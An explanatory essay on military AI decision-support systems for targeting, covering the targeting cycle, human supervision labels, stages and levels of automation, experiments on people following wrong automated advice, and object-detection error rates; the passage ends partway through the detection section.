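# Delegating tasks to military AI decision-support systems and the human supervision that remains

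## What military decision-support systems do and who works with them

A military decision-support system is software that processes data to inform or advise a person who formally makes the decision. Armed forces use it to manage supplies, schedule maintenance, move troops, and choose whom or what to attack. Errors in choosing targets have the gravest consequences because they can kill people who were never lawful targets.

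*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, compares military decision-support systems with a navigation app, which proposes a route and warns of traffic jams while the driver steers. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the military systems by whether they produce descriptions, predictions or prescriptions. If a drone films a vehicle, for example, the software may label it an armoured fighting vehicle, which is a description. It may add, with 85 per cent confidence, that the vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and then recommend a strike with long-range artillery. An officer who receives only the label can compare it with the picture, but checking the recommendation means checking the identification, the threat and the choice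 of weapon, and the officer may see none of the reasoning that connects them.

### From decision trees to language models

The earliest systems date from the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), these systems relied on complex decision trees, to which developers gradually added domain knowledge. A rule-based program always gives the same output for the same input. If it calculates an aircraft's range from fuel and speed, an officer who doubts the result can redo the calculation. But someone has to write every rule in advance, and some systems of the 1980s accumulated so many rules that they became impossible to maintain.

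Operations researchers meanwhile built mathematical models of combat, from the lethality of a single weapon to the course of a whole campaign. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that few of the tactical and operational models not based on physics have been adequately validated. Commanders still receive these models' results as an aid to thinking, so the problem of poorly tested advice predates AI.

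In machine learning, developers give a program many labelled examples, and the program derives its own rule from them. It then labels a new object "missile" based on how closely the object resembles the missiles in its training data. This works for tasks where nobody could write the rule by hand. Holland Michel calls such systems non-deterministic because they may give different outputs for the same or similar inputs. Many image classifiers do give the same image the same label every time, but even then the user has no readable rule to consult when a label looks wrong.

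Large language models, which generate text and are trained on vast quantities of it, are the most recent addition. Vendors advertise them for drafting briefings, answering questions in plain language and proposing courses of action, which are plans that state who does what, when and with what resources. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose assistant that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a remote vehicle. They worry that, without clear limits showing which tasks developers have tested, operators will use the tool for tasks nobody has validated it for, though they do not object to language models as such.

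### The people and their work before AI

Five roles recur in targeting, though their titles and boundaries differ between armed forces. The sensor operator steers a camera or radar, keeps an object in view and reports what appears. The intelligence analyst watches the footage, reads intercepted messages, compares sources and writes a judgement of what they mean. This is slow work. By 2019 US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video, and people analysed such video by hand before Project Maven, a US programme to automate part of the task. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, so most of the work that software could take over comes well before any decision to fire.

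The planner connects the commander's aims to particular targets and weapons. American air planning relies on specialists called targeteers, who determine exact coordinates, select munitions and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. They had software for this long before the current wave of AI. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) lists a standard program for estimating the effects of weapons and another, mandatory across the US joint forces, for estimating collateral damage. These tools calculate from what a person enters, and Holland Michel warns that operators who need a particular result may adjust the inputs until they get it.

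The legal adviser, called a judge advocate in the United States, reviews targets against the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may shoot. American doctrine leaves the final decision to commanders and operators after they have heard the legal advice.

The commander sets the aims, accepts or refuses the risks and approves the attack. Demand for AI is strong at this level. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes this demand to the volume of information that commanders must combine quickly before making life-or-death decisions.

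### How a staff prepares and a commander decides

Delegation means giving a task to a subordinate or a machine while someone else stays answerable for the result. Military headquarters delegated tasks before they had computers. In an American joint operation, a targeting team may collect nominations from the land, air and sea forces and draft one ranked list, which the joint force commander approves in whole or in part. The commander relies on others to watch the video and measure the coordinates.

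That reliance is reasonable for several reasons. Staff members with different training handle the same file, and any of them can object. The commander can ask the analyst why a building counts as a depot and get an answer. Planners and intelligence specialists in the unit that will carry out the attack check the data again, including the angle at which the weapon should hit. In many armed forces, the request also goes to a more senior officer if the estimated civilian harm exceeds a set threshold.

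When software takes over part of the staff's work, some of these safeguards need replacing. Unlike a human subordinate, a program bears no legal responsibility for what it does. The ICRC, in its observations on Holland Michel's study, insists that responsibility for legal determinations stays with individuals and their commanders. It also endorses his warning about systems that merge several analyses into one output. Each analysis once passed through a person, but the merged result may reach the commander without anyone having had a chance to object.

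### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six phases, but in practice these overlap, and staffs often return to an earlier one. A hypothetical target, a fuel depot that supplies an advancing enemy armoured brigade, illustrates the order of the phases.

1. **End state and commander's objectives.** The commander states what the operation should achieve, here a halt to the brigade's advance. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, consider meaningful AI support at this point more an aspiration than a fact, although wargaming software may influence the aims indirectly.

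2. **Target development and prioritization.** The staff studies the brigade's fuel supply and nominates the depot, that is, puts it forward as a candidate for attack. Intelligence agencies vet the evidence. The staff then validates the target, asking whether it still matters and whether an attack would comply with the law. The depot may go on the ordinary target list or on a restricted one, while hospitals and churches belong on a no-strike list. Software can take over a great deal here: searching reports, combining images with intercepts, proposing candidates and ranking them. It can also leave things out, and a site that it never brings up may get no human attention at all.

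3. **Capabilities analysis.** Planners compare weapons and estimate both the damage to the depot and the danger to people around it. Computers already perform much of the calculation. Newer tools can suggest which weapon to pair with which target.

4. **Commander's decision and force assignment.** The commander approves the ranked list or strikes items from it, and the staff assigns aircraft and sensors. Software can propose the assignment, a problem that Holland Michel likens to matching cars with passengers in a ride-hailing app.

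5. **Mission planning and force execution.** The crew plans the flight, confirms the target and attacks. Software can follow a moving object, warn that it has reached a given place or recommend a change of plan.

6. **Assessment.** Analysts judge whether the attack had the intended effect. Programs that compare images from before and after can help, but if one wrongly reports the depot intact, the staff may order a second strike on it.

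This is deliberate targeting, in which the staff has time to include the depot in a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that the staff identifies too late to include, and it compresses much of the work into the fifth phase. Crews commonly follow a shorter sequence, which begins with finding, fixing and tracking the target and ends with engaging it and assessing the result. In a reservation to the 2016 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine (replaced in 2021), Italy held that positive identification belongs to the fifth phase only in dynamic targeting, where it comes in the "fix" step. The timing matters for supervision because later identification leaves less time for anyone to question it. Holland Michel reports estimates that AI could cut some target searches from hours to minutes, and others from minutes to seconds.

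### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Governments have debated these weapons for years at the United Nations in Geneva, but decision-support systems have received comparatively little attention, as Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*.

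An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, but when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person must believe the output and act on it before it causes harm. Autonomous weapons also operate only during the execution of a mission, while decision support can be used in every phase.

The same legal rules govern attacks that use autonomous weapons and attacks that use decision-support systems. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and take precautions. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before switching it on, so the assessment may no longer be correct when the weapon fires. With decision support, a person makes the assessment at the time of the attack, but it is unclear how far that person may rely on the system's output.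 The ICRC considers that relying on a single system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law.

Legal review also differs between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons, but whether it covers decision-support systems is unsettled. Blanchard and Bruun report the ICRC's argument that the duty extends to software built into a weapon platform and to software that influences how forces use their weapons.

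The border between decision support and autonomous weapons is least stable close to the moment of attack. In the American Patriot air-defence system's manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it alone, so one setting moves the same equipment from one category to the other. Habit can have a similar effect. Blanchard and Bruun argue that operators who approve every recommendation as it arrives are using decision support as a de facto autonomous weapon. Wood and colleagues nevertheless treat the two as separate classes, arguing that a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. Both positions are tenable. The distinction helps in deciding what tests and legal review a system needs, but it is a poor guide to how much judgement an operator exercises at a given time.

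### In, on and out of the loop

Militaries and their critics commonly describe the human role with three labels. People are *in the loop* if they must approve each action, *on the loop* if they can veto an action that will otherwise go ahead, and *out of the loop* if they have no part in the action once the system is running. These labels roughly match a 2012 US Department of Defense directive's division of weapons into semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous (Vestner, 2021, *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*).

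Each label describes a person's formal power to approve or stop something, but not what that person can see, how long they have, or whether they can check another source. Two officers might both have to approve a strike on the fuel depot. The first has the video, the analyst's reasons and an hour to request another flight over the site. The second has a coordinate, a confidence score and twenty seconds. Both are in the loop, but only the first could discover that the target has been misidentified and is actually a dairy.

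Nadibaidze and colleagues describe targeting as a network of many people and interconnected systems, although the single label "decision-support system" suggests one loop. They conclude that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. For example, an officer who approves a strike on a depot may have had no part in the filtering that put it on the screen. In that case, the officer can reject a bad nomination but cannot notice a target that the filtering left out. Supervision depends on what a human can still see, check, change or stop after handing over a task, which in turn depends on which part of the work the machine does: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action or implementing it.

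## Kinds and degrees of delegation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages. The machine may gather and filter data (information acquisition), combine the data into an assessment (information analysis), choose what to do (decision and action selection) or do it (action implementation). The order follows a simplified picture of how a person handles a task. Within one system, designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from slightly to completely.

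Stages 1 and 2 are cognitive support, stage 3 covers decisions and stage 4 is operational execution. People use the phrase "decision support" both for a program that labels a vehicle, which is stage 2, and for one that recommends a strike on it. The recommendation belongs to stage 3 because it names an action, but the level of delegation is low, since a person can still turn it down. Of the outputs that Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish, descriptions and predictions fall under stage 2 and prescriptions under stage 3. Ranked lists can fall under either. A list that sorts vehicles by how likely each is to be a rocket launcher belongs to stage 2, but one that sorts them by which to strike first belongs to stage 3.

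### One vehicle through four stages

Suppose a brigade is looking for a mobile rocket launcher that has been shelling a town. A drone films twelve kilometres of road for six hours.

At stage 1, software scans the film and forwards forty seconds that show a long vehicle under some trees. The analyst can study the clip and dismiss it, but has no time to watch the other six hours. If the launcher was on a different stretch of road and the software missed it, the analyst cannot tell from the screen. If the software also steers the camera, the drone may never film that stretch of road, leaving no footage of it to review.

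At stage 2, a program compares the clip with a radar track and an intercepted radio signal, and labels the vehicle a rocket launcher with 80 per cent confidence. The data are correct, but the program has misclassified a crane lorry of about the same length as a rocket launcher. An analyst who sees all three sources may notice that the radio signal came from a farm 600 metres away, but one who sees only the label and the percentage has no sources to compare.

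At stage 3, the software proposes an artillery strike within ten minutes, before the vehicle moves off. The officer now has to judge the timing and the weapon as well as the identification. If the screen shows only this proposal, the officer has to think of alternatives unaided, such as sending a second drone or waiting until the vehicle has left the village. The clip and the radio report may be on someone else's screen.

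At stage 4, the officer approves the strike, and the software calculates the firing data, passes them to the guns and tracks the vehicle until impact. The officer can still call off the strike if the system allows it and there is time. The software can introduce new errors at this stage, for instance by losing the lorry at a junction and following a different vehicle. But it may also carry out this stage correctly and hit the crane lorry.

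Each stage uses the output of the one before it, so executing a later stage accurately does not correct a wrong label. A person who does one stage by hand can catch mistakes from earlier ones, so the position of the manual work in the chain matters as well as the amount. For example, a brigade could automate the search completely and leave the choice of action entirely to its officers, or it could have analysts identify vehicles by eye and software match each one with a weapon.

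### Ten levels of authority

The stages describe which work the machine does, but not how much say the person keeps. To describe that, researchers usually use a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Later authors reworded the levels slightly. The table summarizes them and applies them to the suspected launcher.

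| Level | What the computer does | What the officer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Work out and weigh every option |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choose from the set or go outside it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose among these few, perhaps without seeing the rest |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow it, ignore it or replace it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the officer approves | Approve or refuse |
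| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Stop the strike within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learn of the strike afterwards and prevent the next |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Ask what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Wait for a report that may not come |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Recommendations fall at levels 2 to 4, the low levels of stage 3. From level 5 upwards the computer also carries out the action, so these levels combine stages 3 and 4. The scale also makes finer distinctions than the three labels for the loop. An officer is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop from level 7.

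The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the officer does nothing. If an officer turns away to answer a radio call, the strike on the crane lorry waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The numbers only rank the levels, and the steps between them are not equal in size. Like the labels for the loop, they also leave out how long the officer has to decide and what evidence is on the screen.

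The scale works best for choices of action. For stage 1, it is more useful to ask whether the software highlights part of the data or hides the rest. An analyst can still check the other vehicles if the software draws a red box around one, but not if it removes them from the display.

### Degree of automation and situation awareness

Researchers combine stages and levels in a single measure, the degree of automation. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain that the degree rises when a system reaches a higher level within a stage or extends to a later stage. A program that labels the vehicle and recommends a strike therefore has a higher degree of automation than one that only labels it.

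The measure cannot rank every pair of systems. For example, one program might identify vehicles entirely by itself but never suggest an action, while another gives weak hints about identity and then lists several ways to respond. The first has the higher level at stage 2, but the second reaches a later stage. These two differences have no common unit, so we cannot say which program is "more automated". Armed forces will often face such pairs when they compare products from different vendors.

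Much of the concern about high degrees of automation is about situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into these three parts. For the officer in the example, they are knowing where the vehicle is, recognising it as a launcher or a crane lorry, and expecting it to turn towards the village. In a common test, researchers pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator about the current situation. Some psychologists object that competent operators need not remember such facts if they know where to look them up, and prefer to ask questions while the screens stay on.

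Automation could reduce people's awareness of the situation in two ways. People who work out an answer themselves remember it better than people who receive it, so an officer who compares three possible strikes learns more about the area than one who approves a ready-made strike. Automation also frees attention, which staff in a busy headquarters will quickly give to other work. Both mechanisms imply that more automation helps while it works but leaves people worse prepared when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

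### Pooling the experiments

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, revisits a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on degree of automation (DOA). Three of them had published the meta-analysis with another researcher. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task, in fields such as aviation and process control. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks.

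For each experiment, the team put the conditions in order of their degree of automation, with fully manual work at zero. It then ranked the same conditions by results, and gave two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Otherwise they shared a rank. Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree, ran from −1 (more automation always went with worse results) to +1 (more automation always went with better results). In the version that allows for shared ranks,

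τ = (C − D) / √[(C + D + X)(C + D + Y)]

where C is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, D the number that they put in opposite orders, X the number that share a rank only for automation, and Y the number that share a rank only for results.

Suppose an experiment compares three aids of increasing degree, and the third gives significantly better results than the other two, which do not differ from each other. Two of the three pairs have the same order for degree and results, and the remaining pair is tied on results, so τ = 2/√(2 × 3), or about .82. τ is the same whether the third aid saves half a second or half an hour. The team then averaged the taus with equal weight, so an experiment with a dozen participants counted as much as one with a hundred.

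More automation was associated with better routine performance, with an average tau of +.51 over 16 experiments. It was also associated with worse recovery, meaning how well people did the task by hand when the automation broke down altogether (−.34 over nine experiments). Recovery was worse after more automation in five of the nine, three found no relation, and one suggested the opposite. Situation awareness also tended to be lower with more automation, with an average of −.29 over 11 experiments. Five of these suggested a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

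The awareness figure deserves less weight than the others because the team counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness. That is a reasonable guess about any one error, but the figure then partly measures the same errors that poor awareness is supposed to explain.

Six of the 18 experiments compared aids that analyse a situation with aids that select an action. In these six, tau rose to +.68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for recovery. The team concluded that people become much more vulnerable once the machine does some or all of the choosing. This would be important for military use, because the greatest danger would arise when an aid goes from labelling to recommending.

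However, only two of the six experiments measured recovery. The one by Manzey and colleagues has a tau of −.82, and the one in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) has a tau of −1. Allowing for rounding, their average is the −.90. The same laboratory in Berlin ran both experiments, and its members also took part in the meta-analysis. Two such closely related studies are a weak basis for a general rule about where to draw the line, although the connection is no reason to distrust the experiments themselves.

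### A closer look at the Berlin experiment

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm sounded, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair while keeping the oxygen level steady. One group of 14 worked without help. A second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault (stage 2). The third group's aid also listed the actions to take (stage 3), and the fourth group's aid also carried them out once the student approved (stage 4).

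The session had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first, and the three aided groups had their aids in the next three. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the fourth block, and the groups worked without aids in the fifth.

While the aids were right, aided students diagnosed nearly all faults correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the unaided group. The students whose aid also acted were the fastest, at 20.9 seconds per fault, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups.

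Losing the aids did much less harm than one would expect from a figure near −1. Students in all three groups still diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and somewhat faster. The groups differed only in how long the oxygen level stayed outside its limits. On that measure, students whose aid had given only the diagnosis, or the diagnosis with a list of actions, had improved since the first block, while those whose aid had acted for them had become slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak. It also suggests a different boundary from the one in the meta-analysis. The harm appeared between stages 3 and 4, when students stopped carrying out the actions, not between stages 2 and 3, when they stopped choosing them.

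Students in all three aided groups followed the wrong diagnosis in the fourth block: six of the 14 with the diagnostic aid, seven of the 14 with recommendations, and five of the 14 whose aid also acted. The differences between these groups are too small to be meaningful with 14 students in each. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 identified the fault correctly, so whether students had an aid mattered more than which aid they had. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to recognize the mistake, but they had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it. Similarly, a log showing that an officer opened the video before approving a strike would not prove that the officer had taken in its contents.

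### Wrong advice and broken machines

A total breakdown is obvious. If the targeting software in the example stops working, the brigade loses speed, and its officers may have forgotten how to plan a strike by hand, but the breakdown does not lead anyone to attack the crane lorry. A confident label or recommendation that is wrong is more dangerous. Several of the individual experiments measure this kind of failure, but the pooled recovery figure does not.

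Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people decide which targets to engage in a "sensor-to-shooter" simulation. They compared an aid that organised information with three that helped to make the decision, the strongest of which recommended a single best choice. Correct support made decisions faster. Wrong support made them less accurate than unaided decisions, especially when the aid recommended a single choice. The information aid had an advantage over the decision aids when the automation was more reliable, but both kinds did harm when it was less reliable. Failures may be especially risky when an aid seldom fails.

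Researchers therefore need to vary reliability and stage separately in experiments. They might, for example, test each kind of aid at 50, 70 and 90 per cent reliability. Yes-or-no advice that is 50 per cent reliable is no better than a coin toss, and an operator would do best to ignore it.

An older experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) used an air-defence task, which is closer still to a military decision. People had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some received the aircraft's status, some a recommendation, and some both. When this support was correct, all three groups did better than people without it. When it was wrong, performance suffered more among people who had received only a recommendation than among those who had received only the status. People given only the status still have to work out what to do, which gives them a chance to notice that something does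 not fit.

Professional pilots showed a similar pattern. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how they dealt with ice on the aircraft, which calls for different responses depending on whether it forms on the wing or the tailplane. One aid reported where the ice was, and another also told the pilot what to do. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the information was correct, but when it was wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had told them what to do. Manzey and colleagues note that the pilots followed the wrong advice even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it.

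Not all the results agree. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator objected within a fixed time. People using the more automated aid recovered better after it failed completely, apparently because they had spent longer checking its diagnoses. The cause is uncertain because the veto deadline also changed the time pressure and practice had a strong effect. Still, people may check more carefully when they know the system will act unless they object. It is unclear whether they would keep doing so through a night shift with two hundred proposals.

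Delegation at stage 1 also carries risks. In a search task with head-mounted displays, arrows and small maps showing a target's location helped people more than a picture of the target did. But people also followed the most effective cue more blindly on the 17 per cent of trials in which the cue was wrong. Pointing to a location was enough to stop them looking elsewhere, even though the software had not identified the object or made a recommendation.

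Together, the experiments on wrong advice moderately support the idea that recommendations are riskier than information. Rovira, Crocoll and Sarter, with their colleagues, found the difference in three tasks, and the Berlin experiment was too small to rule it out. The experiments do not show that an officer will reliably catch a wrong label.

Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a label improves the accuracy of decisions by 5 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong, while a recommendation improves it by 8 points or lowers it by 50. With a reliability of r, the average gain is 5r − 20(1 − r) for the label and 8r − 50(1 − r) for the recommendation. At 95 per cent reliability, the recommendation gains more, at 5.1 points against 3.75. At 90 per cent, the label gains more, at 2.5 points against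 2.2. The two are equal at about 91 per cent. A commander would also have to weigh the kind of error, because the average counts a missed launcher and a destroyed crane lorry with its driver inside as the same loss. Reliability measured on a test range is also a poor guide to reliability in the field if the enemy has since begun to disguise its vehicles.

### Do the findings hold for professionals?

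The sharpest criticism of this research comes from Jamieson and Skraaning, two specialists in process control. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments used participants who were not students. Two of the four tested military personnel, but one gave them a task outside their expertise and the other a futuristic task that only partly matched it. The remaining two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Routine performance was better with more automation in one of the four experiments, worse in another, and no different in the other two. Only the experiment with the controllers measured recovery from a breakdown, and it found no effect.

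Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pooled results may predict how people behave in simple settings, but they object to applying them to complex ones, where many automatic devices interact and staff have years of experience. The meta-analysis found no effect of expertise on the trade-off, but it included so few professionals that it could hardly have detected one.

This criticism is sound about recovery but weaker about wrong advice. The critics' comparison counts the pilots' experiment only as a case of better routine performance, because the meta-analysis recorded only total breakdowns as failures. But the pilots were experts in a realistic simulator, and they did worse when the wrong advice came with an instruction. This is the best evidence from professionals on wrong advice, the type of error that matters most in targeting. It supports the distinction between information and recommendations,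 although it comes from a single experiment about ice on aircraft.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report a test with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran their procedures without automation in one condition and with three increasing degrees of computer help in the others. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload did not fall as expected, and the crews did not handle failures any worse.

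In their reply, Wickens and colleagues argue that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant did not close, but the computer that ran the procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns an assistant that gives wrong instructions or stops working, and a more capable assistant that remains correct might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also note that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures.

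Wickens and colleagues raise an equally serious objection to the awareness measure. After each scenario, crew members said which plant readings had been important, but an experienced operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, an officer may know that the direction of a suspected launcher is important without knowing that it has turned towards a school. The crews reported feeling further removed from the work as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues think these reports deserved more weight than they received.

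They add that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. A statistically non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. Bayesian analysis could help distinguish the two, because it estimates how strongly the data support "no effect" over a given effect. But Wickens and colleagues concede at the end of the reply that the pooled experiments included few real operators, and that the question remains open for real work settings.

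In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson responded to the point about the valve with a broader classification of failures. It covers simple breakdowns inside an automated function, sensors that feed false data to automation that otherwise works as designed, and designs that mislead their users. This broader classification is useful for military systems because a detector may work as its developers intended and still mistake a wooden decoy for a real launcher. An experiment that only switches the aid off or breaks a valve elsewhere in the plant does not reproduce that situation.

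Laboratory experiments also differ from military work in how the aid's errors are distributed. Researchers usually scatter errors at random, so participants can learn how often the aid fails but not when. Professionals may learn that a detector is less accurate in fog or mislabels cranes as launchers, and checking more carefully in those cases would make them better supervisors than the students were. But many experiments present several failures in one session, and people detect later failures better than the first, so an officer who has seen a thousand correct labels is in a worse position to catch an error than a participant who caught one ten minutes ago.

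### The dispute over levels as such

Some critics reject the idea of levels regardless of the experimental results. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies. Pilots, however, select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, and the many possible combinations cannot be ranked as successive levels. Several airlines dropped the fixed levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful for design, and nobody said yes.

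Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich (2018), who design teams of people and robots, object in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* that levels focus attention on whether the person or the machine performs a function. They would instead ask how the two depend on each other while performing it. The person needs to see what the machine is doing, foresee what it will do next and redirect it, and the machine needs usable information about the person's intentions. Giving the machine more to do also need not reduce the person's control, as a one-dimensional scale implies it must. For example, software that searches all six hours of film and shows the analyst, on request, every long vehicle it rejected does more work than a simple filter and gives the analyst more control.

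David Kaber, an engineer who has long worked on levels of automation, concedes that the existing models predict performance poorly. He still recommends refining them, arguing that they are convenient and that designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a lack of alternatives does not justify trusting poor predictions in systems where mistakes kill people. They doubt that more detailed levels would help, because finer categories need even more data on human performance, and researchers have not collected enough for the coarse ones.

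Much of the disagreement comes from using one framework for two purposes. Despite the criticism, the four stages still work well for describing a system. A buyer or lawyer who uses them has to ask whether a product filters, labels, recommends or acts, and can see when a vendor is calling all of these "support". Parasuraman and colleagues treated the stages as separate from the start, so they never required the same level of automation at every stage. In one exercise with a naval uncrewed surface vessel, specialists compared designs that used a uniform level throughout with one that set different levels for different parts of the decision cycle, and found the mixed design the most realistic.

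The framework is much less reliable for predicting errors. A procurement office that writes "level 4, therefore safe" into a contract would be relying on evidence that does not exist. Once the office knows which stages the software covers, it would do better to ask, as Johnson and his co-authors do, whether the officer can see the sources, anticipate the next step and change it in time. However, the office cannot use these questions to predict how many wrong recommendations an officer will accept.

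### Language models and the boundary between stages

The pooled experiments date from 1990 to the early 2010s, before the current generation of image classifiers and language models. Few studies have yet compared the four stages directly using such systems. The older results concern human attention and memory, which have not changed, so people will probably also follow wrong recommendations from newer software, though how often is unknown.

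Language models make the stages harder to separate. A staff officer might ask for a summary of the reports on the vehicle under the trees and receive a paragraph that begins with the radar track, calls the vehicle a launcher and ends by advising a strike before nightfall. The paragraph combines acquisition, analysis and a recommendation. Even to write a summary, the software has to select which reports to mention, and a sentence such as "the window for action is closing" implies a recommendation without listing it as an option. If the same software can also send orders to a drone, it covers stage 4.

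A proper test would give trained officers the same sensor data and the same rare errors, and change only the form of the output. Some would receive a label with its sources, others the label and a recommended strike, and others a strike that starts when they approve it. The researchers would count how many crane lorries each group attacked and how many real launchers it did not attack. The test would also need to last long enough for the officers to get used to software that is nearly always right. A two-hour session would be too short, because people are most suspicious of a tool when it is new.

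## Detecting and labelling objects in sensor data

Object-detection software takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. For one frame of drone video, the list might include a box around a long shape under some trees, labelled "lorry" with a score of 0.83. The boxes direct the analyst's attention, which makes detection part of stage 1, and the labels begin the analysis in stage 2.

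### How software turns an image into boxes

Developers start with images on which people have drawn the boxes by hand. A neural network predicts boxes for the same images, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its boxes closer to the hand-drawn ones. After many rounds of this, the network can produce boxes for images that nobody has labelled.

Labelling takes a great deal of work. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people had labelled more than 150,000 images for Project Maven's first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million within weeks. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the programme in 2026, told The Wire China that military volunteers labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The software learns from such mistakes, so if volunteers often label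 crane lorries as rocket launchers, the detector will too.

Aerial photographs are usually too large to process in one piece. For *AegisBench*, a test of software that searches for missing people from the air, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) cut each 4,000-by-3,000-pixel photograph into 20 overlapping tiles, searched every tile and merged duplicate detections. Satellite images need the same treatment on a larger scale. Radar images record reflected radio waves instead of light, so detection software must be trained on labelled examples of them, and an analyst without radar training will struggle to check its detections by eye.

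A confidence score of 0.83 means that a label has an 83 per cent chance of being right only if developers have confirmed that about 83 of every 100 detection boxes with that score are correct, in conditions like those of the mission. Otherwise the score only ranks boxes from more to less likely to be correct. The software hides every box that scores below a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the analyst sees no box around a lorry that scored 0.83 and could miss it among the trees.

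### False detections and missed objects

A detector can flag something that is not a target, or fail to flag something that is. An analyst who opens a false detection can dismiss it, but nothing on the screen reveals a missed object. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

miss rate = FN / (FN + TP)

share of alerts that are false = FP / (FP + TP)

TP is the number of targets the software flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of other objects it flags by mistake.

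Suppose a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 50 are targets. The software finds 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. That gives 45 correct alerts and about 100 false ones (1 per cent of 9,950). Only 31 per cent of the roughly 145 alerts are correct, even though the detection rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low, because the other objects outnumber the targets by 199 to one. The table adds a stricter and a looser threshold, with invented but plausible error rates.

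| Threshold | Targets found | Other objects flagged | Alerts | Alerts that are right | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 45 | 78% | 15 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 145 | 31% | 5 |
| Loose | 98% | 5% | 547 | 9% | 1 |

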